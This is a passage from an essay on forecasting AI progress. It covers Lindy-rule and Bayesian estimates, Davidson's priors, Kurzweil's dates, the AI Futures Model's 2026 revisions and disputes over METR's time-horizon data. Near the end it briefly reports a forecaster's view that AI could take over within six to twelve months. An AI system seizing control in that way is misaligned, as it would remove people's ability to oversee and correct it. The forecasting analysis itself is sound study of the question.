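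In the last row, the waits are dependent for another reason. Nobody knows the true average wait, and if breakthroughs are hard to find, all three waits will probably be long. Short waits no longer offset long ones, so the 90th percentile rises from 32 years to 51, even though the median falls slightly.

### The Lindy rule

Some people doubt that anyone understands AI well enough to estimate these rates. In May 2026, Scott Alexander offered them a default on Astral Codex Ten. It uses only the age of the trend. After *a* years, the chance that a trend ends within *t* more is

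*t*/(*a* + *t*)

If the current era of AI began in 2019, the trend was seven years old, so the chance that it would end within two more years was 2/9, or 22%. That chance rises to 50% within seven more years and reaches 90% only after 63.

Alexander's example is a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. If the sign shows ten minutes, the formula gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the next hour. If it shows 100,000 years, the chance is about one in 900 million. Someone who knows nothing else about geysers would find both answers sensible.

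The rule is a form of Lindy's law, which the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that it can hold even if a trend never becomes more robust. Suppose the trend has a fixed chance *k* of ending per year, called the hazard rate, and every value of *k* between 0 and some maximum *K* is equally likely. The chance that it survives to age *t* is the average of e^(−*kt*) over all these values:

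*S*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*)

The exponential term soon becomes negligible, leaving 1/(*Kt*). A trend of age *a* therefore reaches age *a* + *t* with probability *a*/(*a* + *t*), and subtracting this from 1 gives the rule. The true hazard rate is constant, but each year of survival is evidence that it is low.

Alexander describes Lindy's law as the assumption that a process will, on average, last about as long again, but the formula depends on whether "average" means the median or the mean. With the median, the chance that the process ends within two years is 22%. With the mean, survival falls as (*a*/(*a* + *t*))² and the chance is 40%. Ord points out that the two versions are incompatible, because the median version has an infinite mean.

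Alexander also used the rule to estimate when the next big breakthrough will come. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, and the median wait is nine years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years. He therefore thinks that even people who believe today's language models can't reach human-level AI should give substantial weight to its arriving in the next few years.

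This distribution has a much longer tail than the one for a constant known rate. With a constant rate and a mean wait of six years, the 90th percentile is 13.8 years, but under the Lindy rule it is 81 years for a transformer-sized advance. Alexander treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait because research effort is growing.

A new method also takes time to become useful. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that delay to scaling up, and companies now have enough computing power to quickly test a promising idea at full scale. It also predicts that they will have several ideas ready if language models stall. That seems plausible for a small improvement, but it assumes one of those ideas will work.

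### Choosing the trend and its age

The estimate depends heavily on the trend's start date. If the trend began with the image-recognition result of 2012, it was 14 years old in 2026, and the chance that it ends within two years falls from 22% to 12.5%. Counting from the first reasoning models in 2024 raises that chance to about 50%. Counting from 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field, lowers it to under 3%.

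These answers are about different trends, so they don't really conflict. In the stacked sigmoid model, the reasoning wave could easily flatten within two years while the envelope continues to rise. A forecaster has to decide which trend the milestone depends on before choosing an age.

Selection is another problem, because people ask how long a trend will last only after it has become impressive, and more of them ask as it grows. A reader's comment on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applies this to the wait for human-level AI. If the number of people interested in the question grows exponentially until human-level AI arrives, half of them live during the last doubling. A typical interested person would then be only one doubling time from its arrival, which could be a few years even if the field is 70 years old.

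This argument assumes that we can treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever ask. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) rejects a similar assumption behind the original rule. J. Richard Gott argued in 1993 that we probably don't observe something at a special moment in its life, so there is a 50% chance that we are seeing it in the first half of its life. Caves agrees as long as we don't know the thing's age. Once we do, the chance depends on how long things of that kind usually last. For example, if every trend like this one lasts ten years, one that is seven years old has three years left.

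Caves gives an example from baseball. In 1996, the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, whereas treating all thirty teams as equally likely to win each year gives 26%. They won in 2005. One win proves little, but the second method is clearly better because it uses the number of teams.

According to Caves, the rule works only if we know of no relevant time scale. Ord's mathematics implies a similar condition, that hazard rates close to zero must be possible. If limits on money and electricity add at least 10 percentage points to the chance that the AI trend ends in any given year, the chance that a seven-year-old trend lasts another 20 years falls from 26% to under 4%.

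Alexander prefers to rely on an understanding of the process, when someone has one, rather than on the rule. Forecasters know a good deal about the inputs to AI progress. Compared with what the rule implies, growth is less likely to end suddenly in the next few months, because data centres are already under construction, and less likely to continue at the same pace for decades, because ever larger ones will be difficult to pay for. The rule seems more useful for predicting when the next wave will arrive, since nobody has comparable information about undiscovered methods.

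### An estimate from 2021

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to estimate when human-level AI would arrive from very little evidence. He defined it as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort went into AI research and that it hadn't yet succeeded, and asked what that person should believe about when it would succeed.

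The traditional answer to such questions is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. With one trial a year, 64 years of failure imply a 20% chance of success in the following 16 years, by 2036. The Lindy rule gives the same answer, 16/(64 + 16).

Davidson thought this was far too high. In 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten, although hardly any ambitious technology arrives that quickly. He looked at how often other ambitious research goals had succeeded and chose 1/300 for the first year instead. The chance by 2036 then becomes

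16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 4.2%

Davidson's model is the Lindy rule with 299 years added to the age of the field. The added years represent the prior belief that the problem is hard, and they outweigh the 64 years of actual failure. So Davidson concluded that past failure is a weak reason to expect human-level AI to be far away.

He also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of research done so far, and as a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Both had been growing fast, so more trials would fit into the years to 2036. This raised the chance of human-level AI by then to 8% with the research definition and 15% with the computing one. His overall estimate combined all three definitions and included a 10% initial weight on human-level AI being impossible. It put the chance at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

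Davidson tested how the 4.2% estimate would change if human-level AI needed several separate achievements instead of one. It rose to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. Needing more breakthroughs delayed the date in the earlier result but not here, because Davidson kept the chance of success within the first 100 years fixed and didn't assume that any particular number of achievements was still missing.

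A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's method, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial" with a probability of its own. Davidson had already argued that the trials needn't be real, because they are a way to build a distribution over how much effort the goal will take, and other ways would give similar results from similar inputs. This answers the objection, but the choice of 1/300 is still a judgement, and changing it to 1/100 or 1/1,000 changes the 4% to about 9% or 1.5%.

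The 8% can't be checked until 2036, but some of its inputs already look outdated. Davidson's central estimate assumed that nobody would spend more than $1 billion on the computing power for one AI system by then. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, also by Ord, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in January 2025 expected AI smarter than almost all humans to cost tens of billions of dollars or more. Davidson's high estimate of 18% allowed for $100 billion.

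A larger problem is that the method counts the years since 2020 only as further failures. Davidson calculated that if human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2025, the chance by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Most forecasters instead raised their estimates because AI had improved so much. Ord, for instance, gave about a one-in-five chance that AI would transform the world within five years of March 2026.

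In 2022, Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* listed the neglect of such evidence as a weakness, but said it made the near-term estimates too high because AI was still far from human level. By 2026, the same neglect made those estimates too low. Davidson also wrote that his method is less useful when people can measure what fraction of the work is done. Time horizons are an imperfect measure of this, so there is much less reason to start from ignorance now than in 2021.

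### What a fast year shows

Forecasters can combine the two models and update their weights as evidence comes in. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds of the first model over the second are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence under the first model divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose someone starts with even odds between foom that needs one breakthrough and a stack that needs three, and the pace of AI progress then doubles within a year. Under foom, such a year had a 40% chance, because AI would increasingly help with research before the trigger. Under the stack, it had a 15% chance, roughly the probability that a new wave begins in a given year when the mean wait is six years. The odds become 40 to 15 in favour of foom, a probability of 73%. The median arrival date moves from 9.4 years away to 6.4, and the chance of arrival within five years rises from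 31% to 42%.

The same year would have been much less surprising under a different stack of sigmoids. In the earlier example, where ceilings rise tenfold every three years, the fastest year of each cycle brought more than twice as many doublings as the slowest, without any help from AI. If such a stack speeds up about once every three years, the odds are only 40 to 33 in favor of foom, and the probability of foom rises from 50% to 55%.

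A year in which progress speeds up can fit both models because the start of a steep wave looks like the start of a feedback loop. The models' predictions differ more for the following year. Suppose foom gives a 60% chance of another speed-up, while the stack with long waits still gives 15%. If progress speeds up again, the probability of foom rises from 73% to 91%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 56%.

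Evidence about the cause of the first speed-up can matter as much as a second year. If foom gives an 80% chance that AI was responsible for most of that speed-up, and the stack gives 40%, then learning that AI was responsible raises the probability of foom from 73% to 84%, and learning that it wasn't lowers it to 47%. Resolving the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli over AI's share of the speed-up at Anthropic could therefore decide which model a forecaster favours. AI's help would show that a feedback loop exists, but would not show that the loop is strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

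Years that pass without the milestone are also evidence about which model is right. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after five years is 43% if it needs one breakthrough and 95% if it needs three. Someone who began with even odds on the two models should then lower the probability of the faster, one-breakthrough model to 31%.

All these numbers depend on each model's predictions, which people can easily adjust after seeing the result. Runchey wants forecasters to say in advance what would prove them wrong, and proposes a formula that Sornette developed for financial bubbles. It combines growth that accelerates towards a critical date with small oscillations that get closer together. If the time horizon data showed no such acceleration or no oscillations, Runchey would give up the idea that the trend is approaching a sudden change. But the formula has seven adjustable constants, and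 METR's series is still too short to estimate them reliably.

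## How published forecasts have used the two models

### Target dates at the Singularity Institute

Several dates that forecasters set decades ago have already passed. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the deadline for building an AI smarter than people, though he preferred 2005. The plan was to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself. He set the deadline because he feared that nanotechnology would otherwise arrive first and destroy humanity. He wrote that 2010 was not the most likely date, and that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020.

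Yudkowsky's actual guess was 2008 to 2015, which he widened to 2005 to 2020 to be fairly safe. In early 2001, a member of a mailing list recalled that Yudkowsky's date had once been 2035, then 2025, and was now 2008. He answered that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late.

He had moved his expected date 27 years earlier over about five years, mainly because he had come to think the programming would be easier. The original plan needed open-source volunteers and a new AI industry, because he thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note saying that a private team might build one in three stages. He used foom in the forecast only to assume that little human work would remain once the seed AI could improve itself.

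The range ended in 2020 without a seed AI of this kind, so the forecast failed. Yudkowsky had thought 2005 was within reach if someone gave him $100 million a year. Nobody did, but AI companies have since spent far more than that every year and still need human researchers. The failure is evidence against his estimate of the trigger date, but it is little evidence about what happens after a trigger. Yudkowsky later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

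### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Starting from the price of computing, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a Singularity in 2045. In an interview published as *Kurzweil, Ray*, he put the brain's capacity at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that level by the end of the 2000s, and the same capacity to cost a thousand dollars by 2020.

The first prediction was about right. A supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 2008, and another passed 10¹⁶ in 2011. The second prediction was too early. A graphics card that went on sale for $699 in September 2020 performed about 3 × 10¹³ calculations per second, so $1,000 bought less than half of his lowest figure and less than a two-hundredth of his highest.

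The 2045 date depends on much faster growth. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which he equated with ten billion brains. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines have a billion times the capacity of all the people alive in 2005. For the computing power that a thousand dollars buys to grow from 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045, it must double 33 times in 25 years, or about once every nine months. If it doubled every year, the date would be 2053, and if it doubled every two years, 2086.

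Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 depends on the growth rate continuing to rise. He had argued in 2001 that it would, predicting that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. In terms of the stacked sigmoid model, he expected new waves to keep arriving faster.

Kurzweil's 2029 date is still open, and it looks much more plausible now than it did to early critics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity Is Far*, saying that superintelligent AI was less likely than commonly supposed even a century later. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 2011 criticism by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who mainly thought Kurzweil was too optimistic about the pace of brain science and AI.

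Allen may have been right about brain science. Kurzweil said fast hardware would be useless without software, which he expected to come from learning how human intelligence works. Language models did not need that knowledge. If human-level AI arrives around 2029, Kurzweil will have been right that cheap computing was important but largely wrong about where the software would come from.

Other forecasters who reasoned from hardware got a wide range of dates. AI Impacts reports that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, estimated 2028, and that the AI researcher Marcus Hutter estimated not much later than the 2030s. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he predicted 2040. Forecasts could vary even when the hardware trend was steady, because forecasters still had to decide how much hardware human-level AI needs.

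### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote AI 2027, replaced its April 2025 timelines model with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder. An AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model measures capability in effective compute, so its threshold for an Automated Coder must be in those units. To set it, the forecasters extended METR's time horizon trend and guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need. The threshold is the effective compute they estimated an AI would have when the trend reached that horizon.

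Next, the model simulates the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Software improves as research effort accumulates. That effort depends on coding labour from people and AI, the computing power available for experiments, and "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Better AI adds coding labour and taste, which speeds up further software progress, so AI reaches the threshold sooner.

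Coding labour alone can't speed up AI progress forever, because a company with unlimited programmers would still have a limited number of chips for experiments. Once chips are the limit, research taste matters more, since it gets more out of each experiment. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches the best human researcher's. Whether progress then keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. This is the earlier question about the returns parameter, with taste as the main source of gains.

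The model also contains a sigmoid, a logistic curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve's ceiling is above 100%, so the share reaches 100% on a definite date. Lifland and colleagues consider a ceiling of exactly 100% unrealistic because people would always be better at some of the coding. If people do whatever AI can't, a rise in the share from 90% to 95% halves the work left for them, and so does a rise from 95% to 97.5%. The coding speed-up can therefore grow faster and faster even as the curve flattens.

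The forecast depended heavily on the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon needs less progress than the last. Assuming instead that every doubling needs the same amount of progress, with the other settings unchanged, delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from around the early 2030s to 2042.

### Two revisions, in April and August 2026

The first big revision came from assuming faster growth in the time horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Eli Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, at 80% success, from three years of work to one. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

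A rough calculation reproduces Kokotajlo's shift from late 2029 to mid-2028. Late 2029 was about 43 months away. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 reduces that to 31 months. Lowering the requirement by a factor of three removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months, which leaves 25. The shorter doubling time accounts for about two-thirds of the change.

By August, the forecasters had found two other ways to set the requirement. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolated the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. That takes 21 months, so the simple version of the method gives May 2028.

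Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Changed estimate | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, as in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | April 2030 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Today's uplift is the least certain number, even though people could measure it now. The lower bound comes from a METR experiment that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The survey's estimate may be too high, since staff at an AI company may overrate the company's product.

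The third method used revenue. The leading AI company's yearly revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, so Lifland and colleagues extended that relationship and guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. They were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. But they chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they could have leaned unconsciously towards answers they already believed, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

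In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. With data up to July, the figure was closer to 75%, a pace they estimated would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

### Why the early dates agree and the late dates don't

The August forecasts for the Automated Coder assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, without government intervention to slow them down.

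| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

The 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, the medians span a little over two years, and the 90th percentiles span 40 years.

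The three forecasters agree on the early dates partly because they had little room to disagree. The forecasts date from mid-August 2026, so a 10th percentile in January 2027 was only five months away. All three had also seen the same fast recent trend, which only had to continue or speed up a little for the Automated Coder to arrive that soon.

The late dates depend on what happens if the trend breaks, and the forecasters had very little data on that. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's estimate. His median was 15 months away, his 10th percentile about a third of that and his 90th about three times as far. That is roughly the spread one would expect from someone who is unsure of the growth rate but sure of the overall pattern. Lifland's median was 41 months away, and his 90th percentile was 13 times as far as his median.

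Lifland added time to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the previous model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. He forecast 2030 instead, and by August he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He also worried that a shortage of good training data could slow AI progress.

Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he cut its probabilities from 70% to 60% for January 2030 and from almost 90% to 80% for January 2035. One of his concerns was that AI's judgement and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill, which would slow the uplift trend. He also mentioned a rumoured backlog of gains from pretraining that could have made progress in 2026 unusually fast. That would be the steep part of a sigmoid, and extrapolating from it would put the date too early.

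A small probability of a stall is enough to produce such a gap. Suppose someone starts with Kokotajlo's distribution but adds a 15% chance that the current wave flattens and the Automated Coder is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 60 years. The 10th percentile moves by less than a month, while the 90th moves from 2030 to about 2046. So Kokotajlo and Lifland can agree about nearly everything that will happen in the next year and still publish 90th percentiles that are decades apart.

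### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed all of these forecasts. Lifland and colleagues took METR's twofold speed-up to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

They had expected this level of acceleration about five months later, even in the AI 2027 scenario. The finding that events were moving at 75% of the scenario's pace was based on different evidence. It combined many predictions, and uplift was one of those furthest behind. Based on METR's report, uplift instead appeared to be ahead of the scenario.

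Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now expected one in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They reached the new date with several simple extrapolations and with the full model.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Includes further acceleration by AI |
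|---|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | No |
| Growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 | No |
| Staff estimates of labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 | No |
| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 | Yes |
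| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's finding | February 2027 | Yes |

To get a date in 2027, the forecasters only need to assume that the recent, faster pace will hold for another year, not that progress will keep accelerating. The feedback loop matters more for what comes afterwards, because they can't use the simple methods to predict how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to something more capable.

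The full model gives an earlier date because it includes the extra speed-up from automation and usually starts with better research taste, at about the level of a median human researcher in September 2026.

The forecasters got the February 2027 date by running the existing model and keeping only the simulations in which AI sped up progress about 1.7 times by November 2026. They also tried a second filter, which required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May. This made the dates later because it removed the simulations in which the speed-up was growing fastest.

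Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence, but here it relies heavily on one measurement. When a model assigns a probability below 4% to an event that then seems to happen, the measurement may be wrong, or the model may be wrong in a way that none of its simulations captures. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, a twofold speed-up includes at most a 1.4-fold contribution from AI, and the filtering kept the wrong simulations.

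Lifland and colleagues looked for their mistake in both the model's parameters and its structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by AIs close to the Automated Coder level. They also inferred that each extra ECI point had recently been adding more to research speed than the one before, which fits Davidson's view that a moderate rise in capability had made AI much more useful for research.

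The December 2025 model gave later dates largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. That assumption is the likely weak point, because METR's estimate suggests that the model lowered the speedup too much, at least for Anthropic.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people slowed development. He also asked why forecasters had needed METR's report when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

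According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano had argued against Yudkowsky for a "slow", continuous takeoff, so his new forecast illustrates how a gradual curve can still reach a threshold early.

### Naam's objection

On 21 November, Naam argued that AI's performance on real work inside AI companies contradicts forecasts like these. He compared the length of task that AI completes with 80% success, as extrapolated from benchmarks, with the lengths found at OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The lengths in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times those at either company.

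His largest ratios compare the companies' results with those of the best models anywhere. On that basis, the estimated horizon for 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark, and such tasks are tidier than ordinary work. A forecaster who extends the benchmark trend is then predicting when AI will finish year-long tidy tasks, which could be well before it can run a research project.

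His main evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published three days earlier, which measures how coding agents are affecting the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length, counting only work that agents finished without human help. Applying METR's logistic formula to these rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a rough time horizon for each month.

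| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October horizon at 80% is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so his figure for OpenAI looks about right. The 80% horizon also grew slowly, at a rate that would double it in about 19 months. But the horizon at 50% doubled in five months, which is not far from METR's 3.6 months on its benchmark. The same data can therefore support either near-stagnation or rapid growth, depending on the chosen success rate. The numbers at 50% are more reliable, because the ones at 80% extend the formula to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups.

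The two horizons are so far apart because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. In October, doubling task length reduced the success rate only from 46% to 35%. This may be partly because each group of tasks mixes very different kinds of work. EconoTimes reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If an AI is good at some kinds of work and bad at others, the kind of task matters more than its length, and no single horizon describes the AI well.

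Naam has responded to three objections: that ECI might not be the best basis for the comparison, that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the tasks might be impossible. The last would affect the 80% horizon most. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible, no AI can exceed 80% overall, and its 80% horizon will stay near zero however capable it becomes.

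The second objection is hard to settle because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Naam criticised the company for this and for redacting parts of METR's report. These omissions make Anthropic's internal results the hardest for outsiders to check, yet the November forecasts rely on Anthropic more than on any other company.

Other researchers had found a much smaller gap. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are only two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, and about 20 times longer on large programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check. These estimates use a 50% success rate, which may explain part of the disagreement with Naam.

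METR expects horizons on different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It also defines task length by how long someone new to a project would need. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a task OpenAI puts at two hours might be much longer by METR's definition, which would shrink the gap.

Naam's criticism is strongest against forecasts that treat time horizons on benchmarks as a measure of real work. It partly applies to the December 2025 model, which used METR's time horizon to set the requirement for an Automated Coder but modelled research taste separately. It affects the November forecasts less, because they rely mainly on how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much AI contributes. But a superhuman AI researcher has to do messy work, and in October OpenAI's agents still failed at or needed help with more than half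 of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. If the success rate on both groups of tasks keeps following the logistic curve through the March and October figures, it will reach 90% in early 2028, close to the company's target. This assumes a ceiling of 100%. If current methods can't solve a quarter of the tasks, the success rate will level off at 75% until a new wave begins.
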